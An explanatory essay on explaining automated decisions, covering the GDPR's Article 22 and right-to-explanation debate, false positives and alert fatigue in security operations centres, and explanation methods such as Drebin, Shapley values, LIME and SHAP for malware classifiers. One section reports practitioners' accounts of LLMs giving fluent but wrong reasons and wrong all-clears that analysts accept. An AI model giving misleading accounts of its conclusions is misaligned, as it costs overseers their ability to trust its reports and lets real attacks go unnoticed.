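# Explaining automated decisions in cybersecurity and under the GDPR's right to explanation

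## Automated classifiers, explanations and the GDPR provisions

An automated classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Banks use classifiers on payments, mail providers on messages, and security teams on files and network traffic. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and which took effect in May 2018, restricts some automated decisions about people and requires organisations to disclose information about the logic behind them. This is popularly called the "right to explanation", a phrase that does not appear in the regulation.

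When a bank's fraud classifier locks a customer's account, both the customer and the bank's fraud analyst may ask why. The analyst has to decide whether to lift the lock and whether the classifier is making the same mistake with other customers, and she is allowed to see everything the bank holds. The customer wants the account back and needs to know what to correct or dispute, but depends on what the bank is willing or legally obliged to disclose. The bank has a reason to limit what it discloses, because a thief who had taken over the account could ask the same question and use the answer in the next attempt. The GDPR's rights belong to the customer, while the analyst needs an explanation to do her job well.

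### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose the bank's classifier calculates a score by adding 30 points for a login from an unknown phone, 25 for a login from abroad and 20 for a transfer to a new payee. The bank has set the threshold at 70. The customer was on holiday with a new phone and paying a hotel for the first time, so the score was 75.

That lock is a false positive, because the classifier flagged a harmless person. A thief who logs in from inside the country on an unknown phone and pays a new payee scores only 50 and gets through. This is a false negative, a real threat that the classifier missed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of 80 would keep the customer's account open, but it would also let through every thief who scores 75.

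Because honest logins far outnumber fraudulent ones, even a good classifier may lock out mostly honest people. In a hypothetical service with a million logins a day, 100 of them fraudulent, a classifier might catch 90 of the fraudulent logins and wrongly flag one honest login in a thousand. It would produce about 1,090 locks, about 1,000 of them on honest customers. So a customer who asks why they were locked out may well have good reason to.

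*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same chain for decisions about people in general, in which an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome.

### Two things that people call an explanation

An explanation of a system describes how a classifier works in general. For the bank, it would list the three signals, their points and the threshold of 70. An explanation of a decision describes why the classifier reached one particular result. For this login, it would list the scores of 30, 25 and 20, which total 75. The bank could publish the first kind before anyone logs in, and it would be the same for every customer. The second kind can exist only after the decision. In *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*, a set of slides on the GDPR, the law professor Edwards uses the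 legal terms *ex ante* for general information and *ex post* for the details of an individual decision.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, if the customer had used the old phone, the score would have been 45 and the account would have stayed open. This explanation is short and useful to a customer, but it is just as useful to a thief trying to avoid detection.

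Explaining a decision made with a points table takes only arithmetic, because anyone can read the model directly. Many classifiers cannot be read this way. When a model combines hundreds of signals through thousands of decision trees, for example, engineers use a second method to explain its decisions afterwards. One such method changes the inputs one at a time, records how much the score changes, and reports the signals that changed it most.

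An explanation is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. Engineers call an explanation faithful if it names what drove the output. Suppose a model locks an account whenever the phone is new *or* the login is foreign, and both are true of a customer's login. Removing either signal alone leaves the account locked, so a method that changes one input at a time would wrongly indicate that neither mattered. An analyst with access to the model can catch this error, but a customer generally can't.

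### Who is who, and which words bind

The GDPR calls the customer the data subject, the person whose personal data someone processes. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A vendor that only runs the software on the bank's instructions is a processor, and the bank remains responsible for informing the customer. Each member state has a supervisory authority, an independent regulator to which data subjects can complain. National courts hear disputes and can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds them.

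The GDPR consists of 173 recitals followed by 99 articles. The articles create rights and duties, while the recitals form a preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself.

Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, a solely automated decision with serious effects "should not concern a child", but Article 22, which governs such decisions, does not distinguish between adults and children. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national regulators before the GDPR, addressed this difference in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. The regulators concluded that the recital does not amount to an absolute ban, and they recommended only that controllers should not, as a rule, take such decisions about children.

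### Article 22: the decision itself

The rule originated in France. The Sénat's text of the bill that became the data protection law of January 1978 barred administrative and private decisions that judged a person's behaviour on an automated profile alone. It also gave everyone a right to know and contest the reasoning in automated processing whose results were held against them. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive made the restriction on decisions a European rule, and the GDPR carried it over as Article 22.

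Article 22(1) gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision produces legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" the person. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour or reliability.

Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the Article 29 Working Party reads it as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Part of its reasoning is that Article 22 makes an exception for explicit consent. That exception would make little sense if the paragraph only gave people a right to object, since nobody can both object and consent to the same processing. On this reading, the bank needs to qualify for an exception before it starts using the classifier.

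The GDPR does not define "legal effects" or "similarly significant effects". Regulators give cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing entry to a country as examples of legal effects. They consider a decision similarly significant if it can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples include decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places. By these tests, an account lock that one phone call lifts in ten minutes probably falls outside Article 22. Article 22 does apply if the bank permanently closes the account based on the classifier's output, because that cancels a contract. It very likely also applies to a lock of several weeks that stops someone paying the rent.

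Article 22(2) lists three exceptions. They apply when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or when the data subject has given explicit consent. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the contract exception fails if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank would argue that it has to stop a transfer within seconds, at times when no analyst is on duty. A critic would reply that the bank could have texted the customer to confirm the payment.

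Security tools fit most naturally under the exception for authorising laws. Under Recital 71, such a law may cover, among other things, the monitoring and prevention of fraud and tax evasion and the "security and reliability of a service" that the controller provides. The exception still requires an actual law, so a bank cannot rely on the recital alone.

Article 22(3) applies to the contract and consent exceptions. It requires the controller to provide suitable safeguards, including at least the data subject's rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Explanation is not on this list. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

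Article 22(4) restricts the use of special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. Controllers may base automated decisions covered by Article 22 on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest with a basis in law, and both cases require safeguards. A bank that adds voice recognition to its fraud score has to take this rule into account.

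White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026) that member states had only just settled their position for negotiating amendments to the GDPR, so the 2016 wording still applied. Rijo reports that the United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 with a provision, in force since February 2026, that permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve special categories of data.

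### What "solely" means

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's summary for the public, treats processing as automated when it takes place "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on every lock.

According to the Article 29 Working Party, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 does not apply if the machine in effect produces a recommendation and a person weighs other factors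 before making the final decision. The Working Party also expects the controller to record the degree and stage of human involvement in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

The lock at two in the morning was therefore solely automated, and the analyst's review at eight does not change that, because the decision had already taken effect. If the bank had left the account open until she reviewed the case, whether the decision was solely automated would depend on what she was able to do with the case. An analyst who sees only "75, lock?" has little to weigh the score against.

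When the software gives the analyst better reasons for a decision, her review becomes more meaningful. This makes the decision more likely to fall outside Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. The customer would then lose the special rights that the article provides.

### Articles 13, 14 and 15: the information

Three provisions oblige the controller to inform, and their wording is the same. The controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind and, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences for the data subject. The provisions differ in timing:

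- **Article 13(2)(f)** applies when the controller collects data from the person directly. The information is due at that moment, which for a bank customer is typically the opening of the account.
- **Article 14(2)(g)** applies when the data come from elsewhere, for instance from a company that sells lists of suspicious devices. The information is due within a reasonable period, at most a month.
- **Article 15(1)(h)** applies when the data subject asks. Someone can ask after the lock as well as before it, and the controller normally has a month to answer.

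When the account opens, the bank can only explain the system, because it has not yet made a decision. A request under Article 15 can come after the decision, but the GDPR uses the same wording for both disclosures.

The Article 29 Working Party sets a fairly practical standard for what makes information meaningful. The controller need not disclose the full algorithm or explain its mathematics, but it should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, however complex the system. The result should be "sufficiently comprehensive for the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision". In the Working Party's example of a refused loan, the lender names the main characteristics it considered, where it got them and why they are relevant. The information comes from the application form, records of past arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. A lender that relies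 on a score from an outside agency must be able to explain that score too, which matters for any firm that buys its classifier from a vendor.

In the same guidelines, the regulators interpret Article 15(1)(h) more narrowly. They write that the data subject should learn the envisaged consequences of the processing, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and receive general information on the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". This is hard to reconcile with understanding the reasons for the decision. Under the narrower interpretation, the bank tells its customer that it considers phone, country and payee, and that the phone counts most, but it does not have to disclose that this login scored 75.

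The customer can learn somewhat more from the personal data themselves, to which Article 15 also gives access. In the regulators' view, this includes the data that went into a profile and the resulting profile. Article 16 gives a right to have errors corrected, so a customer who finds a "login from abroad" on a day he spent at home can contest it. If the classifier is a points table, he could work out the explanation of the decision from the inputs and weights, but he could not do this if it consists of thousands of decision trees.

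Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, though the outcome "should not be a refusal to provide all information". Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict data subjects' rights where necessary and proportionate, for instance to prevent or detect crime, so national law may let a fraud or security team disclose less than a lender must. Where a decision falls outside Article 22, the regulators call it good practice to give the same information, and the controller must still tell the person enough to make the processing fair.

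### Recital 71: the word "explanation"

Only Recital 71 contains the words "explanation of the decision". It repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds that the controller should give the person specific information and, if asked, explain its decision.

Edwards sets out the argument for a legal right to explanation. Where an exception in Article 22(2) allows a controller to make a solely automated decision, the controller or the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards, and under Recital 71 these should include an explanation. She also lists weak points in the argument, including that a recital can only guide interpretation, not impose obligations. The Article 29 Working Party quotes the recital's list when it describes appropriate safeguards, and adds that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how the controller made it and on what basis.

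Recital 71 also says that solely automated decisions should not concern children, but regulators did not read this as a ban because Article 22 contains none. From 2016 to 2018, scholars debated whether the recital's reference to an explanation, which is also missing from Article 22, creates a legal right. The Court of Justice later ruled on what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

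## A security alert without a reason: what ambiguity costs

At 02:14 a monitoring tool at a manufacturing company raises an alert: possible data theft, server FS-02, score 72. The alert goes to the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks and handles alerts. The analyst on duty sees it in a SIEM, a platform that collects logs and alerts from the whole network and groups related ones. She can close the alert or pass it to an incident investigator, who may cut the server off the network. If she closes it and the theft is real, the thief goes on copying files. If she passes it on and the event is harmless, the factory may lose a working server for the night.

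Three different things are unclear to her, and an explanation of the decision would clear up only one of them.

The analyst may not know what the traffic was. A network monitor reads copies of the packets and has to predict how the receiving machine will put them together. Ptacek and Newsham showed in 1998 that two systems can process the same packets differently, so an attacker can send traffic that looks harmless to the monitor but works as an attack on the target. Plain text can also be ambiguous. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes a SOC manager whose customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. Every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands such as "drop table" into a website's input.

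She may not know what the score means. A 72 might mean that 72 in 100 such alerts turn out to be real. It might instead mean that the transfer was more unusual than 72% of transfers, or that a theft from this server would do damage rated 72 out of 100. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed a researcher who found even a plain confidence score unnerving, because in security "you don't want to be 72% confident".

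The analyst may not know why the tool flagged the server. It could have reacted to the transfer's size, timing, destination or encryption. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that commercial tools very often attach one sentence about a generic filter, while the vendor keeps the logic behind it secret. The responder had little respect for such alarms.

### Why most alerts are false

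Attacks are rare among ordinary events, just as fraud is rare among a bank's logins. Suppose the company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious. The classifier detects 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds excellent. It produces 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alerts and 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

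19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%.

About 2 alerts in 100 are real, although the classifier judges 99.9% of all events correctly. Even if it caught all 20 attacks, only 2% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.002%, or one wrong flag in 50,000 harmless events.

The base rate also changes what a score means. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events, and a score of 72 means a 72% chance that an event in that sample is malicious. Events like this one are then 72/28, or about 2.6, times as common among malicious events as among harmless ones. In live traffic, the odds that an event is malicious start at 20 to 999,980, and multiplying them by 2.6 gives a chance of roughly one in 19,000. That is far below the 2% average across alerts, which the strongest alerts raise.

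In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formalising this problem and consider it a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. Real ratios can be worse than the example. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, about 79,000 a day. Only about one in 10,000 of the daily alerts was linked to a true attack. The SOC protects a supercomputing centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users, and Yang (2024) described part of its network as open, so a bank's figure could well be different.

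### Alert fatigue

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, the 1,020 alerts in the example take 170 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, every day. A SOC typically has two to ten people. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying on the tool's own severity rating, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. The survey defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of them exceeds what the site can tolerate.

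The standard example is the retailer Target, whose new $1.6 million malware detector caught the intruders' software in 2013. The SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, and the attackers stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, though they could not test this.

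"99% False Positives" draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 staff of varying seniority at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms, all of which the team still had to look at.

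That estimate needs some care because most of these alarms were what the interviewees called benign triggers: the rule matched what it should, but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps for an old application. This distinction may help explain why the SOC staff Kokulu and colleagues interviewed for a 2019 study did not see false positives as a major problem. It also limits what an explanation can do. "This machine runs a vulnerable version of Java" is a faithful explanation of the alert, but it does not help an analyst who needs to know whether the company has accepted the risk.

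### What a reason changes

If the alert about FS-02 included a reason, such as that between 02:00 and 02:14 the server sent 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an address it had never contacted, the analyst could compare this with the backup schedule. If the company had switched to a new backup provider the day before, she would close the alert and ask an engineer to adjust the rule. Otherwise, she would know which connection to cut and which files to check. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) argues that explaining alerts helps the analyst confirm a threat faster and shows the team how the intruder got in, which it needs to know to keep him out.

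If reasons like this one cut the checking time from ten minutes to two, the day's alerts take 34 hours instead of 170. Reasons also let the team group alerts by cause. If the backup caused 400 of the 1,000 false alerts, the team can deal with all 400 through one check and one exception. However, with that exception in place, a thief who copies files during the backup window will go unnoticed.

The reason alone does not make the alert any more likely to be real, because it comes from the same inputs as the score. On average, such alerts are still false 98 times in 100. The analyst can get a better estimate by comparing the reason with information the classifier didn't have, in this case the backup schedule. If she can't compare it with anything, the reason is of very little use to her.

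Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so much on using machine learning to detect network intrusions while hardly anyone used the results in live networks. They answered that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. Many of these systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. Such an alert shows only that the traffic is unusual, but to act on it the operator needs to know who is doing what to which machine, and whether it violates the rules of this particular network. Sommer and Paxson also named as obstacles the serious consequences of errors and the enormous variety of ordinary traffic, which makes harmless deviations common. They recommended, among other things, narrowing a system's task, understanding what it can and cannot detect and why, and giving the analyst additional information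 to speed up the inspection.

The observation about deployment is now dated. In the 2022 survey, only 2 of 20 practitioners reported using tools based on machine learning. Mink and colleagues found that 14 of their 18 participants had used or designed such tools, though they had recruited people with experience of security classifiers. The observation about the gap between an anomaly and a report has held up better. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which indicates that something is wrong but leaves the driver to find out what.

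Ten of their interviewees wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine so they could understand the attack. Their first reactions to four kinds of explanation were mostly positive. Of 18 interviewees, 16 thought similar past examples would help, 16 liked an object's history, 15 liked highlighted features and 14 liked a confidence score, though nobody thought the score would help them understand the attack. They also asked for advice on the next step, such as which addresses and ports to block. Many were giving opinions on explanations they had never worked with, and the sample left out Europe because the university's ethics board was wary of the GDPR's consent rules.

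### Do explanations improve decisions?

Evidence from actual use is less favourable. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, summarise two earlier studies. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found that generic explanation techniques often fail analysts under time pressure, who need short explanations they can act on. Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied an explanation tool deployed in a security team and found that the analysts used it little and that it did not make them more accurate.

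A laboratory experiment suggests the opposite. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 24 people each judge 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. The AI's recommendation came with a confidence display, a short written rationale, a counterfactual explanation ("if the source address were not on a threat list, this alert would drop in priority"), or a hybrid, which was a confidence display that the reader could open to see a rationale.

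| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their mind after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants did worst in the confidence-only condition, which is close to the alert that reads "score 72". This result is weaker than it looks in the table, because each percentage is based on 96 decisions, half the participants were students, and the difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the changes of mind under the hybrid "justified", but the experiment counted every change, for better or worse.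 An explanation could do harm when the AI is wrong, but the published results do not separate those alerts from the ones it got right.

### Being right without a reason

Analysts often cannot give a reason. In April 2025, twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries each spent half an hour on six cases from their own SOC's past alerts, with their usual tools and access. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, report that 60 of the 72 decisions were correct, but only 22 of the 57 explanations given for correct decisions were valid. Eleven analysts recognised that some alerts about software developers' traffic were harmless, but only one could explain why. Several confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal.

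I think the 83% is weak evidence that experts don't need reasons, because four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. In the example with 1,000,000 events, dismissing every alert would be right about 98% of the time but would miss every attack. The analysts also complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, which lists each machine's role and owner. They had trouble finding and filtering it in time, and a good explanation could do that for them.

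After an alert is closed, the next analyst can't learn from an unexplained verdict, and an engineer can't use it to correct the rule. If the alert concerned a person, such as an employee whose account the SOC locked, a human reviewer who relied on intuition can't give that person a reason either.

### When nobody needs a reason

In two of the six cases, the security system stopped the threat before any analyst looked, which left no time for anyone to consider the reasons first. It blocked a machine's attempt to contact an attacker's control server in one case and quarantined a malicious script in the other. Target's detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this typical, because most SOCs don't trust their alarms enough to let them trigger anything that could interrupt the business.

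Whether to block automatically depends on error rates and the harm from attacks and wrong blocks, not on having a reason for the individual alert. If the classifier in the example blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about 20 attacks a day and wrongly block 1,000 harmless events, 50 for each attack stopped. Blocking is worthwhile if an average attack does more than 50 times as much harm as a wrong block. That may well be true for quarantining an email attachment, but it's probably false for disconnecting factory servers.

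But how serious a mistaken response seems depends on who is judging it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), one interviewed analyst argued that acting too late is riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another thought automated responses too risky altogether. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already had AI handling part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A mistaken lock matters little to the SOC, but a traveller who can't reach her work account loses a day and will ask for a reason, even though the SOC didn't need one to lock the account.

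Teams also work with graded scores. A manager in the study by Mink and colleagues proposed that people investigate anything below 70% certainty, and added that such a number is easy to communicate to executives. This works if somebody has counted how many past alerts at each score turned out to be real, because the team then knows how much uncertainty remains. Hand-written rules can be unclear too. Another manager described analysts who, when an alert puzzled them, looked for the colleague who had written the rule to ask what it meant.

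Security teams accept ambiguity where a wrong block does little harm and is easy to reverse, or where they have measured the error rate, so the claim that they cannot accept it is too strong. Neither condition holds for an alert like the one about FS-02.

### When the reason misleads

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can readily produce fluent reasons, and the worry has changed as a result. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners with experience of using LLMs, from 17 organisations. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious risk, above fabricated output. Their greatest fear was that an analyst would accept a wrong all-clear. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

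One manager described how this happens. People use the model for everyday tasks, it works, and one day they skip the review. Then they skip it again, until the model is making decisions nobody assigned to it. The interviewees also blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. We can't tell from these perceptions how many attacks analysts miss this way. Some complaints, such as those about generic answers, concern models that better ones have since replaced. People may well be more tempted to skip reviews as the models improve.

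Many interviewees hoped that reasons and sources would protect them. Others doubted it. One engineer had seen models give plausible reasoning for wrong conclusions, and an analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable. Mink's interviewees had earlier raised the same danger, warning that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false positive.

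A majority wanted the models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Because attacks are rare, this would add a lot of checking for few extra detections. Suppose that doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% raised detection from 99% to 100%. The SOC would catch one more attack every five days, and would have to check 5,000 more false alerts for each one. More false alerts cause fatigue, which leads people to stop checking.

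*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research from other fields showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on automation, but reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. The analyst can check the reason about 40 gigabytes and an unknown address in a minute by looking up the address and the backup schedule. To check "Behaviour consistent with known data theft techniques", she would have to do the whole investigation herself, so she will either ignore it or believe it.

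Hahn and colleagues describe a SOC that seems to have handled this fairly well. Two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and built LLM tools with the analysts. One tool drafted reports on the cause of an incident. Its instructions required it to reuse concrete details from the logs and to mark missing facts as unavailable instead of guessing. The analysts treated its output as a provisional hypothesis and adopted it only after checking that they could follow it, that it was consistent and that it saved work. The study covers a single SOC, the researchers assessed tools they had built themselves, and they did not measure missed attacks. One enthusiastic user was a new recruit who started investigations with the tool, and in Rajhans's experiment novices were the most inclined to trust fluent text.

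Another remedy in the automation research is to have people commit to their own decision before they see the machine's. The analyst would look at the raw record of FS-02 and write down "theft" or "harmless" before opening the explanation. This takes longer than reading the explanation first, so a SOC has time to do it for the few alerts on which it might disconnect a server, but hardly for all 1,020.

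## A malware classifier: what its explanation says and whether it is true

The reason given for an alert helps an analyst only if it actually drove the score. This is easy to guarantee for a simple classifier. The standard example is Drebin, which scores Android apps for malware using a sum that anyone can check.

### Drebin, a classifier that anyone can read

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed Drebin to check apps on the phone itself and show the owner what looked dangerous about them. Drebin goes through an app's code and manifest without running the app, and lists features such as a request to send text messages or the address of a server. The manifest is a file in which every Android app declares the permissions and hardware it needs. The apps in the study contained about 545,000 different features.

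Each feature s has a weight w(s), positive if it points to malware and negative if it points to a harmless app. The score of an app x is

f(x) = Σ w(s), added up over every feature s that x contains,

and Drebin flags the app if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. The bank's points table works the same way, except that here a learning method, the linear support vector machine, finds the points. It looks for the weights that separate known malware from known harmless apps by the widest margin.

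Suppose a wallpaper app has five features and the threshold is 1.0. Arp and colleagues report the three positive weights below for FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends texts to expensive numbers. The rest of the example is invented.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calls a function that sends texts | 1.12 |
| Requests permission to send texts | 0.84 |
| Requests the telephone hardware | 0.57 |
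| Has an ordinary settings screen | −0.45 |
| Uses a common image library | −0.30 |

The score is 1.78, so Drebin flags the app. It then fills in ready-made sentences with the features that have the largest weights, and the owner reads that the app sends texts and has asked for permission to do so. A wallpaper app has no reason to send texts, so the owner deletes it.

This explanation is faithful by construction. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out that the relevance values Drebin reports are exactly its weights. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Drebin lists only features that count against the app. A developer who wanted to dispute the verdict would also need the negative weights and the threshold.

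A faithful explanation can still confuse its reader. For DroidKungFu, a malware family that tries to take full control of the phone, one of the most heavily weighted features is listening for changes in the battery level. Its weight is 1.26, more than twice that of access to the phone's identity (0.54). The high weight makes sense only to a reader who knows that this malware uses battery events to start its hidden service.

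A faithful explanation also doesn't show whether the verdict is right. Most of the harmless apps that Drebin wrongly flagged also send texts and read sensitive data. A messaging app would get the same explanation as the wallpaper app, so the owner has to judge whether the behaviour fits the app's purpose. Drebin also missed many samples of Gappusin, a family that mainly downloads other malicious apps and so has little suspicious code of its own.

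Arp and colleagues evaluated Drebin on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps collected from August 2010 to October 2012. They counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Drebin detected 94% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1%. Three earlier methods detected between 10% and 50% at the same false alarm rate. Only one of the ten scanners detected more malware than Drebin, although the scanners raised fewer false alarms. The average American phone had 41 apps in 2012, so a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm on about one phone in three.

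These figures are dated, and the test was fairly easy. Arp and colleagues split the apps at random, so Drebin could learn from apps newer than those it was tested on, which is impossible in real use. Drebin had difficulty detecting a malware family when the whole family was left out of the training data, though adding ten examples improved detection a lot. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues note in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* that several later studies found biases of this kind in tests of Android malware detectors.

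### Shapley values

Other researchers fed Drebin's features into a neural network with two layers of 200 units each. In this network, the effect of a feature such as "sends texts" depends on what else the app contains, so no single weight represents it. The network's classifications therefore need an after-the-fact explanation.

Suppose such a network scores apps from 0 to 1. Feature A is permission to send texts, and feature B is a call that reads the phone's identity. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. For an app with both, the explanation has to divide the rise of 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, between the two features.

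The obvious approach is to add the features one at a time and record how much the score rises, but the result depends on the order:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed this way of dividing the winnings of a game among its players. The values always add up to the whole rise, here 0.8. A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when both are present, and each feature gets half of it.

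In the earlier example, either a new phone or a foreign login was enough to lock the account. Changing one input at a time gave neither signal any credit, whereas Shapley values give each signal half.

For a model with d features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always ½, as in the table.

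The number of sets doubles with every feature, so 20 features require more than a million scores. In practice, programs estimate the values. The most widely used program is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds a small points table for a single decision. It makes several hundred copies of the app's feature list, switches off random features in each copy, and runs the model on each one to get a score. It then finds the weights that best reproduce these scores, counting the copies most similar to the original most heavily. The result looks like a Drebin explanation, but it describes the model's behaviour only for apps similar to this one. A common version of SHAP uses the same procedure but changes how much each copy counts, so that the resulting weights are Shapley values.

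### What the score "without" a feature means

Both methods depend on what the model would output if a feature's value were unknown. A neural network has no setting for "unknown", so the engineer has to choose a substitute. One option is to use values from other files chosen at random. Another is to average only over files that resemble this one in the known features. The two options can produce different explanations for the same file and model.

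Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, show that both options can mislead. They study Windows programs, but the arithmetic is the same for apps. Suppose a classifier scores an app 0.9 if it sends texts and 0.1 if it doesn't, and uses no other information. The average score of all apps is 0.2. Apps that request the telephone hardware often send texts, so their average score is 0.6, even though the classifier doesn't use that request.

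If the engineer averages over similar apps, the score is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.6 with only the hardware request known, and 0.9 whenever the texting is known. The hardware request then gets half of the rise from 0.2 to 0.6, which is 0.2, and the texting gets 0.5. A developer who removed the hardware request would find the score unchanged, because the classifier does not use it. In another collection of apps, those with the hardware request might score below average. The same calculation would then count the request in the app's favour, although neither the app nor the classifier had changed.

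Filling the gap with random values avoids this mistake and gives the hardware request no credit. However, the model must then score mixtures of features from different files. No real program would contain such mixtures and the model was not trained on them, so its scores for them may be close to meaningless.

Mohseni and colleagues also tested what happens when features overlap, as they usually do in programs. They added exact copies of 20 features to a Windows malware detector's data. The total credit of the original features fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. The detector was just as accurate as before. The loss was far more erratic with a second kind of detector, and some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit. Part of this shift may be faithful to how the detector works, since a detector given two identical columns may really use the copy.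 But an analyst who reads the explanation as a ranking of suspicious behaviour would see a strong signal turn into two moderate ones for no reason related to the malware.

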